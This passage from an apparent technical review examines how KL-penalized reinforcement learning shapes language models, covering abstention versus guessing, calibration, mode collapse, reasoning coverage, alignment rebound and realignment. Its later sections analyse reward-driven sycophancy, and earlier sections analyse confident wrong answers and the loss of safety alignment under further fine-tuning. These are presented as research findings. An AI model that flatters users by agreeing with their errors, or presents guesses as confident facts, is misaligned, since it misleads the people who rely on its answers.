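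Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly about leaderboards, but RLVR often uses the same grading in training. Under the *Tulu 3* scheme, "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer. Whether this trains a model to guess also depends on β. Suppose the reference model abstains on 90% of a group of questions it can't tell apart and guesses on the rest. A correct answer earns 1 and β is 0.05. The table shows how often the optimal policy would answer.

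| Chance that a guess is right | Wrong answers earn 0 | Wrong answers earn −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 100.0% | 85.8% |

With no penalty for errors, the policy almost always guesses on four-option questions but keeps nearly all of its abstentions on unknown birthdays. An agent that chose its own default would guess birthdays too, because a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. To test which of these a tuned model resembles, researchers could take a reference model that often abstains, tune it without a penalty for errors, and check whether it still abstains on the most hopeless questions. Spillover could confound the result, because a model that learns to answer every moderately hard question may also start answering the hopeless ones.

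### Abstention and confidence before and after tuning

Studies that compare models before and after reinforcement learning mostly find that the trained models answer more often. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) measured how often four models refused unanswerable questions from three datasets. After training with PPO, refusals fell significantly in every model, as the guessing arithmetic predicts. The trained models do not seem to be falling back on the reference model, which refused more often.

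*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how often the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model gave confident wrong answers across its training stages. The rate in the final RLVR model was 3.83%, 13.7 times the rate in the pretrained model and 37% above the rate after DPO. These ratios imply rates of about 0.28% before any fine-tuning and 2.8% after DPO. The paper attributes the increase to "unconstrained reward optimization", but roughly 70% of it occurred before RLVR began, and both DPO and the *Tulu 3* version of RLVR constrain the model with a reference policy.

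Other researchers study calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this loss of calibration as a general effect of instruction tuning and RLHF, even when accuracy improves.

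The exponential tilt alone should cause some loss of calibration. In the earlier case, two answers have a 60% and a 40% chance of being correct. If a calibrated reference model gives them those probabilities and can't do better on questions of this kind, optimal tuning with β at 0.1 raises the first answer's probability to 0.92, although it is still right only 60% of the time. After tuning, the probability mostly reflects how strongly training favored an answer, so it is no longer a good guide to how likely the answer is to be correct.

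RLHF may separately push models toward sounding sure. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models used with PPO often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. At InstructGPT's β, the KL penalty is too weak to offset much of this push.

The results for RLVR are less uniform. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that it worsened overconfidence on math problems. But the models' average gap between confidence and accuracy was already above 30 percentage points before RLVR, so falling back on the reference model would not have made them well calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model state its confidence, and found that RLVR on math produced only small and mixed changes in calibration.

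*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning calibrated them much better, even on unfamiliar kinds of data. According to the paper, this is because RLVR can reinforce only what the starting model already produces. Among 64 responses sampled per question from the starting models, too few gave the token stating the final decision a suitably uncertain probability for training to reward. In this sense the tuned model depends on the starting model, though it inherits that model's overconfidence along with its other behavior.

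Developers can also reward abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did this in RLVR and found that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. The right reward is hard to find. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trained agents that search for information, agents refused 99.9% of the time with a refusal reward of just 0.05 when reinforcement learning began without prior imitation training. If a correct answer earns 1, refusing is better for any question the agent would get right less than 5% of the time. An agent that always refuses also never gets rewarded for a correct answer, so it can keep refusing even questions it could have learned to answer.

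### What current models do

Hedging is a middle course between guessing and abstaining, and could in principle warn the user that an answer is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how well it does this by asking five open-weight models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key piece of information missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

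The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their answers were wrong 52.0% of the time on incomplete questions, against 39.1% on complete ones. Across both versions, 24.7% of wrong answers contained a hedge, against 11.1% of right answers, but this difference was too small to be much use to a reader. Wrong answers contained hedges slightly more often when the question was incomplete, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions.

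Most of the unhedged errors were plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used assertive words such as "definitely". The models were also told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Sadi and colleagues tested only finished models, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning removed hedges that an earlier checkpoint would have used.

The strongest models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, created AA-Omniscience to measure this on difficult factual questions. At its launch, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A model that answered every question would therefore usually score close to 100%, however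 many it answered correctly.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported the rate as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

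The benchmark's net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so a guess helps only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and about 2% wrongly, for a net score of 46. Opus 5.5 scored 48, with about 65% right and 17% wrong, as inferred from its hallucination rate. Argon usually abstains when it doesn't have the right answer and Opus 5.5 guesses much more often, but their net scores are almost the same.

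A range from 4% to 59% is hard to explain as a general effect of fine-tuning, since all of these models were fine-tuned. The companies' choices of rewards and training examples seem a more likely cause, as in the Llama 2 experiments. The models' reference policies may also have abstained at different rates, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap came from reinforcement learning without access to those checkpoints.

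Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticized are changing. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its overall index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% on avoiding hallucination. If the hallucination component is one minus the hallucination rate, Gemini 4 Carbon would need to be about 58% sure of an answer for a guess to raise its expected index score.

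## Do tuned models stick to their prior behavior?

The cost model's second prediction is that prior log-odds carry over with a slope of 1. Two equally rewarded responses should therefore keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. RLVR produces many such pairs because a checker gives every correct answer the same reward.

### When collapse is the correct solution

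In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) study mode collapse by asking which policy a perfect optimizer would reach, rather than treating it as a training failure, as researchers often do. They point out that lowering β, the weight on the KL penalty, does not help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one, because β changes the relative probabilities only of responses with different rewards.

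Some researchers hope to preserve variety by reversing the penalty, so that it measures divergence from the reference to the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two responses with the same reward have the same denominator, so their ratio still matches the reference.

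Suppose a math problem has two correct solutions. The reference model writes the first 20% of the time, the second 0.1% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. With a small β, the optimal policy writes the first solution 99.5% of the time and the second 0.5%. The second is now five times as likely as before, but it would still appear in only about 8% of batches of 16 attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. By that definition this policy is not multimodal, although it keeps all of the reference model's variety among correct answers, with the two solutions still in a 200-to-1 ratio.

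Unequal rewards cause a more drastic collapse. At a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by more than 10⁴³. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never be seen in practice, even though its probability is positive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) nevertheless argues from the same formula that a policy cannot collapse if its optimum gives every response a positive probability.

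When the better of two responses is rarer under the reference model, β determines which one is more likely after tuning. In a toy simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one response had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the second becomes more likely than the first once β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. In the simulation, this happened between 0.15 and 0.10. The formula therefore works for a policy simple enough to train to completion.

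### Real runs collapse further

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), adjusts the rewards. It picks a high-scoring response $z$ that is common under the reference, then gives every response $y$ above a chosen quality threshold the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

For the rare solution in the example, the bonus is β ln 200, or about 5.3β. An economist might call it a refund of the extra information cost of choosing the rarer response. With this bonus, both solutions are equally likely at the optimum. When β is 0.001, a bonus of 0.0053 is enough to offset the 200 to 1 ratio.

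To test this on a language model, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and any other output earned 0. Across several values of β, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favored. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

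The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory allows. The optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so neither number should vanish unless the base model hardly ever produced it. Some runs apparently settled on 2, the less likely number at the start, and no value of β makes that optimal. The ordinary gradient seems a more likely cause, since it can amplify a chance lead in the early samples. The MARA runs are better evidence that the penalty matters. A fixed bonus for the rarer number would, on its own, eventually make the policy produce only that number, so an even split suggests that the penalty counteracted the bonus.

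The paper's other experiments show smaller effects. In a creative chat task, the base model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, and the GRPO model gave 3.96. The standard error was about 0.25, so there was no clear loss of diversity for MARA to fix. MARA scored 4.14 with the usual penalty and 4.62 with the reversed one. The researchers also trained models that propose drug molecules. MARA raised the number of unique high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. However, the number of broadly different structures fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and rose only from 35 to 36 on the second.

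Random rewards also test the prediction. If each response earns a random number between 0 and 1, all responses have the same expected reward, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and OLMo models this way in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Training on a narrow set of math prompts could improve math performance if the model already favored the right answers, while training on a broad set made the model's output more random and damaged its abilities. Since the rewards carried no information, both changes must come from the training process.

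### Preference collapse

In RLHF, a tuned model that sticks to its prior behavior can go against what people want. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a tuned model inherits the reference model's bias even when the reward model captures human preferences exactly. At a β of 1, the tuned model's odds of picking one answer over another are the labelers' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If 70% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model favors B by 9 to 1, the tuned model picks A only 21% of the time. It would match the labelers only if the reference model favored neither answer.

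Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. When the reference model gives a response almost no probability, the tuned model does the same, even if some people prefer that response. As evidence, they used Llama 2 7B to generate two responses to each of many prompts. The reference model often gave nearly all the probability to one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were far more even.

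This evidence is weaker than it looks. A long answer is usually far less likely than a short one, even when both express the same opinion, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain the lopsided odds. To show that a model neglects a minority view, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

The theory also assumes a much larger penalty than most developers use. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, tuning multiplies the reference model's odds by the labelers' odds raised to the 50th power, so the reference's 9-to-1 preference for B hardly matters. The penalty is so weak that the tuned model picks A almost every time, even though 30% of labelers prefer B. If the reference is neutral, even a 51% majority becomes odds of about 7 to 1. A β of about 0.28 would reproduce the 70–30 split, but a pair with different reference odds would need a different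 β.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. This is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference that gives every response the same probability. Since most strings of tokens are gibberish, they apply the bonus only to responses to which the original reference gives a reasonably high probability. With β at 1, their method lowered the average divergence between Llama 2's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. The remaining gap is large, so either the reference still had some influence or training had not reached the optimum.

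Other remedies change the penalty or its target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty in RLVR with other measures of distance. This might change the course of training, but Xiao and colleagues show that the reference odds remain a factor in the optimum for a class of such measures. *SAGE* changes the reference itself to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several seem plausible. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its outcome. Without a penalty, the policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and adding a KL penalty moves it part of the way back to the reference.

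### How far can tuning go beyond the base model?

A slope of 1 still allows very large changes, because a language model gives every response some probability, and the tilt multiplies that probability. But a rare response may not come up during training. The table assumes a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a β of 0.1, and 16 responses each time a problem is used in training.

| Reference success rate | Optimal success rate | Average visits until a correct response |
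|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 95.7% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | 625 |
| 0.0001% | 2.2% | 62,500 |

In the third row, the objective strongly favors learning the answer, even after the information cost is subtracted. But a run that visits each problem a few dozen times will probably never find the answer, so it will never reward it.

Clay and colleagues showed this by training models to produce a particular movie quote. One Qwen model already produced it about 3.5% of the time and learned it after 40 steps without progress. A smaller one started at about 0.5% and never learned it. When the reward instead measured how closely the output resembled the quote, training could teach behavior that was very unlikely at the start, because near misses also earned some reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the same obstacle in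 reasoning, where a model produces no correct response to reinforce on problems just beyond its ability.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how far RLVR moves models in practice using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. In tests of math, coding and visual reasoning, RLVR models did better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set of technical questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

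Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it could solve. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so the model was not just guessing. On the 2024 AIME, a US math competition with 30 problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23. On a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not add new ones.

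The first half of that conclusion fits the tilt well, but the narrowing does not. With rewards of 0 and 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$ on every problem, so the optimum never has a lower pass@k than the reference on the training problems, for any k. In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, 450 steps of GRPO raised accuracy on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. The model had lost solutions that earned the reward and that the reference model could already produce.

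The controlled runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with a β of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. An information cost should have preserved the base model's rarer solutions, so this result is hard to reconcile with the cost model. It would help to know whether the drop persists across random seeds and at larger values of β.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

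One reply is that RLVR needs more time, or tasks on which the base model had little training. ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, uses a KL penalty and periodically updates the reference model. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL and other RLVR models with their starting models, question by question. Most comparisons allowed 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, but the one for OLMo 2 allowed 256.

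| Trained model | Solved before and after | Solved only after RLVR | Solved only before |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B, math only | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Chance accounts for some of these changes. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, 8,192 attempts will produce a solution only about 63% of the time. Luck could easily explain the difference between 16 and 23, but not the one between 48 and 175.

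On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL raised accuracy on one attempt from 12% to 96%, though both the ProRL model and the base model solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28% on one attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, 40% to 30%. On a few tasks, including coloring graphs with 20 vertices, the ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. So RLVR can expand what a model can solve in practice, even if the model usually loses more than it gains.

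*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) divides training into two stages to try to reconcile findings that a model's reasoning boundary shrinks with findings that it expands. Wu and colleagues also found that, on two math benchmarks, ProRL's coverage rose partway through training but finished below where it had started.

The clearest gain comes from a model that navigates mazes from images. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), the base model solved none of the mazes with two or more turns, even in 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes. The paper takes this as evidence that the base model could not produce any valid solutions, but 512 attempts cannot establish that. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a maze on each attempt would fail all 512 attempts 60% of the time. Skills learned on easier mazes may also have carried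 over to harder ones. The tilt cannot represent this because it treats each prompt separately.

Training on outside examples also seems to avoid the sampling problem. Wu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same math dataset, once with DAPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. With one attempt per problem, the DAPO version solved 41% of the Minerva benchmark and the supervised version solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO version solved 55% and the supervised version 67%. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, raised accuracy at every number of attempts. All these comparisons use models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the gains and losses may differ for the strongest current models.

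### Collapse onto one strategy

Longer training can also leave a model with only one way to approach a problem. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five RLVR recipes, two of which penalized divergence from the reference model. In all five, accuracy on the 2026 AIME improved for a while and then dropped abruptly.

They assign two responses to the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both react similarly to updates from other responses. These groups matched recognizable solution methods fairly well. They prove that, under conditions meant to reflect typical training settings, GRPO and two related algorithms will with high probability concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy, as long as accuracy stays above zero. They also prove that good accuracy across varied problems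 requires a minimum number of usable strategies. Their explanation for the sudden drop is that the concentration eventually conflicts with this requirement.

Under a third theorem, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's reward exceeds the next best's by enough relative to the penalty weight β. This is the same effect as with unequal rewards for single responses, but its size depends on what the model can control.

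Suppose two methods are equally common in the reference, one is correct 90% of the time and the other 80%, and β is 0.001. If the model can choose only the method, the 0.1 gap in accuracy shifts the odds toward the first by a factor of $e^{100}$. If it can also learn to carry out each method correctly, the optimal policy keeps the successful responses in their original proportions, so it uses the first method 53% of the time and the second 47%. Huang and colleagues' theorem describes the first situation, and a real model probably falls between the two.

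The drop in accuracy is harder to explain as a feature of the optimal policy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so a policy with a lower average reward can't be optimal. At least on the training problems, a fall below the starting accuracy must come from the optimizer.

Huang and colleagues prompt the model with several solution methods for each problem during training and keep any one method from growing much faster than the others. This remedy raised accuracy over strong baselines by up to 13.4 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. If the information cost alone determined the result of training, equally successful methods would not need this protection.

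### Do tuned models spring back?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after aligning it, which can bring back its behavior from before alignment. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and divides it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return to that distribution under further training.

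Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They consider a model fitted jointly to a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller third one. As the third grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens faster than the fit to the pretraining data, by roughly the ratio of their sizes, so about 1,000 times as fast if the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the larger dataset is the stiffer spring and stretches less.

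In experiments on models of various types and sizes, performance fell rapidly at first under reverse fine-tuning, then more slowly as the model neared its pretraining distribution. More deeply aligned models returned to that distribution faster. The effect was also stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. These results are stronger evidence than the theorem, which assumes that the model fits all the data at once. Real training uses the datasets one after another, and the most recent one usually has more influence than its size alone would give it.

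Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for rebound after harmless fine-tuning. They trained aligned Llama and Qwen models on sets of 3,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. Each set contained either the examples with the largest gradients (those that would change the model's parameters the most), examples with moderate gradients, or randomly chosen examples.

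| Model and examples | KL to pretrained model | KL to aligned model | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen, moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama, moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

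Before this training, harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and less safe, as elasticity predicts. But every Llama model stayed much closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one, so any rebound was partial. Bach and colleagues also found that large gradients had a modest tendency to point back toward the pretrained parameters in the final layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41, but not in the middle layers.

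Part of this has a simpler explanation. The examples with the largest gradients were often short-answer questions, whose terse answers differed from the aligned models' wordy style. Training on them might make a model resemble its pretrained version only because both give shorter answers. A better test would use new data that resembles neither the pretraining text nor the alignment data, and check whether the model still moves toward its pretrained version.

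Rebound has a different cause from the stickiness in the cost model. With an information cost, the optimal policy depends on the reward and the reference. If developers start a new round of training with the aligned model as the reference and give every response the same reward, the optimal policy is the aligned model. The pretrained model no longer appears in the formula, so the information cost doesn't cause a return to it.

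A penalty for moving away from a reference model could cause rebound if developers kept the old reference and removed the reward. Under mirror ascent, each step would then remove a fraction βη of the policy's remaining shift in log-odds, so the policy would move fastest when furthest from the reference. With a penalty weight β of 0.05 and a step size η of 0.1, it would be halfway back after about 140 steps. But ordinary fine-tuning includes no penalty toward the pretrained model. Even in RLHF, the reference is usually an instruction-tuned checkpoint, so a policy that returned to it would still be well short of the pretrained model's behavior.

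The cost model predicts that equally rewarded responses keep their old ratio, and that a rarer response needs a reward advantage proportional to β to overtake a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues' toy policies behaved this way, but their language models mostly did not, because training exaggerated small differences that the optimum would have preserved. Rebound, the loss of rare solutions and the collapse onto one of several equally good strategies are therefore not the stickiness that the cost model predicts. General closeness to the starting model isn't either, since Shenfeld and colleagues observed it without a penalty.

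## Do tuned models respond to the size of rewards?

The cost model's third prediction is that each extra unit of reward should raise a response's log-odds by 1/β. The rewards here are the ones developers set during training, not payoffs a user mentions in a prompt. The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward should have the same effect as halving β. Researchers rarely double rewards and retrain, but they often retrain with a different β, and those runs can test the prediction equally well.

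### Imitating a different penalty

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, used this equivalence to try out penalties without retraining. Suppose a model trained with penalty β has reached its optimum. The logarithm of its probability ratio to the reference then equals r/β plus a constant for the prompt, so anyone who has both models can multiply that logarithm by a factor λ without knowing the reward. The result is the optimum for a penalty of β/λ:

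$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

In the running example, training with β at 0.5 shifts the log-odds by 2 and raises the better response's probability from 0.1 to 0.451. Setting λ to 2 doubles the shift to 4 and raises the probability to 0.858, the same as training with β at 0.25. Setting λ to 0.5 reduces the shift to 1, which gives a probability of 0.232.

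Nobody can rescale the probabilities of all possible responses, so Liu and colleagues apply the rule one token at a time. They add λ times the tuned model's logits (the raw scores behind its next-token probabilities) to (1 − λ) times the reference model's. Running two models doubles the time and memory required. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to match the combined model.

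The mixture is only what the formula implies, so Liu and colleagues tested whether models retrained at other values of β behave the same way. In a toy test, they trained a small model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, with a reward of 0 for a summary in that range and −1 for any other. As β fell, the retrained models and the mixtures both earned more reward, by similar amounts, and their summary lengths had similar distributions. In a more realistic test, they trained a summarizer of Reddit posts with β at 0.1, retrained it at values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and used Google's PaLM 2 to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The retrained models and the mixtures generally had similar win rates, even at values of λ above 1, where the mixture goes further from the reference than the model trained at 0.1 does.

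The length experiment is evidence against the strong form of the process view. If the number of training steps had determined the shift and β had hardly mattered, the retrained models would all have behaved alike. But win rates and lengths are coarse measures, and two policies can match on both while giving quite different probabilities to individual responses. Liu and colleagues expected the mixture's performance to correlate with the retrained model's, but not to match it perfectly.

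Extreme values of λ produce bad text. On a task of rewriting a list of arguments as prose, a λ of 5 made the model copy the arguments word for word and add stray characters. This could be the true optimum for a flawed reward with a weak penalty, or it could come from errors in the original tuning, which the mixture also multiplies by five. Retraining a model at the corresponding β of 0.02 would help to distinguish these explanations.

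### Do the effects of rewards add up?

If log-odds move in proportion to reward, the effects of separate rewards should add. Suppose training on politeness alone raises a response's log-odds by 3, and training on brevity alone lowers them by 1. Training on the average of the two rewards should then raise them by 1.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) tested in *PoEM* whether the effects of separate rewards add up when the rewards are mixed. They tuned one copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on each reward, then predicted the policy for a weighted mix by adding the copies' weighted shifts from the reference model. For comparison, they also trained a model on the mix itself. Across 11 mixes, using PPO and learned reward models, the predicted policies achieved 78% to 108% of the trained policies' gain in reward. In all 11, the predicted policy was also closer to the trained policy in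 KL divergence than the reference model was.

The results for DPO were worse. After a correction for the overall strength of the shift, the predictions came close to the trained models' rewards. But on 19 of 32 mixes, the prediction was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was, so earning the right amount of reward is weak evidence that a policy has the right probabilities.

Additivity also doesn't show that the penalty sets the size of the shift, because mirror ascent with no penalty produces shifts that are just as additive. In the PPO runs, the trainer also adjusted β to approach a target divergence, which partly cancels any change in the overall scale of the rewards, as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs.

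Hamidieh and colleagues found that the log-ratios to the reference of 20 models trained on 20 rewards had only about half as many effective dimensions as the rewards. They present this as favorable to their method, but it is hard to reconcile with an exact tilt. At the optimum, a model's log-ratio mirrors its reward, so the models should differ from one another in as many ways as the rewards do.

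A related comparison used ten models, each trained on a different reward model. Nine of the log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth, while nine of the rewards explained only 50%. If every model had reached its optimum, the two percentages would have been equal. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the reference model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify. If so, part of a model's response to a reward is a change that many other rewards would also have produced.

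### Reading the reward back from the policy

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that the test equation can also be solved for reward gaps, using the two models' probabilities. DPO fits $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to human comparisons, and researchers call this quantity the implicit reward. If tuned log-odds track reward in general, the implicit reward should rank new responses about as well as an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

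Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that a language model's implicit reward often fails to rank reworded responses correctly. They trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same language model, using the same data and loss. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the researchers wrote four agreeing responses to prefer and four disagreeing ones to reject. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the ordinary reward model still made no mistakes, while the implicit one ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

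A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how language models distribute probability. When training raises the probability of one token, it takes probability from others that could have filled the same position, often words with the same meaning. By contrast, an ordinary reward model uses the network's internal representation of the whole response, which changes little under rewording. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed representations, Razin and colleagues prove that training does not change the difference in implicit reward between two unseen tokens.

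The effect is milder on realistic data. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models usually did better than implicit rewards on paraphrased or translated responses. After training on general chat, implicit rewards did about as well or better on math and code.

Earlier work, such as *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), attributed poor implicit rewards to the language model's limited ability to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a puzzle in which a route must visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, although the model could not write a single valid route.

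With β at 0.1, the tilt multiplies the odds of a response by about 22,000 for a reward gap of 1. A valid route that started with a probability of one in a trillion would still appear less than once in 40 million attempts. The size of a reward can therefore change a model's log-odds by the correct amount without visibly changing what the model writes.

These experiments have two limits as tests of the third prediction. They measure whether the implicit reward ranks pairs correctly, which depends on the sign of the shift, not its slope. They also train on fixed pairs, as DPO does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, so a paraphrase it often produces would receive a reward directly.

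### A reward for agreeing

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is a useful case because it involves a whole class of responses. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the exponential tilt and ask how the frequency of any behavior changes. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so their main theorem becomes

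$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The behavior becomes more common if, among the reference model's own responses, it goes together with a high value of exp(reward/β). With only two classes, agreeing and correcting, the change is

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the reference probabilities of agreeing and correcting, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of exp(reward/β) within each class. Put another way, tuning multiplies the odds of agreeing by $m_1/m_0$.

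The product $p_1p_0$ is largest when the reference model is evenly split between agreeing and correcting, and close to zero when it nearly always does one or the other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a reference model that is confident of the facts is effectively safe from amplification, which is true when the tilt is weak. The table shows how often the optimal policy agrees at InstructGPT's β of 0.02, if every agreeing response scores higher than every correcting one by the same small amount.

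| Reference model agrees | Tuned model agrees, reward gap 0.014 | Tuned model agrees, reward gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 94% |
| 1% | 2% | 60% |
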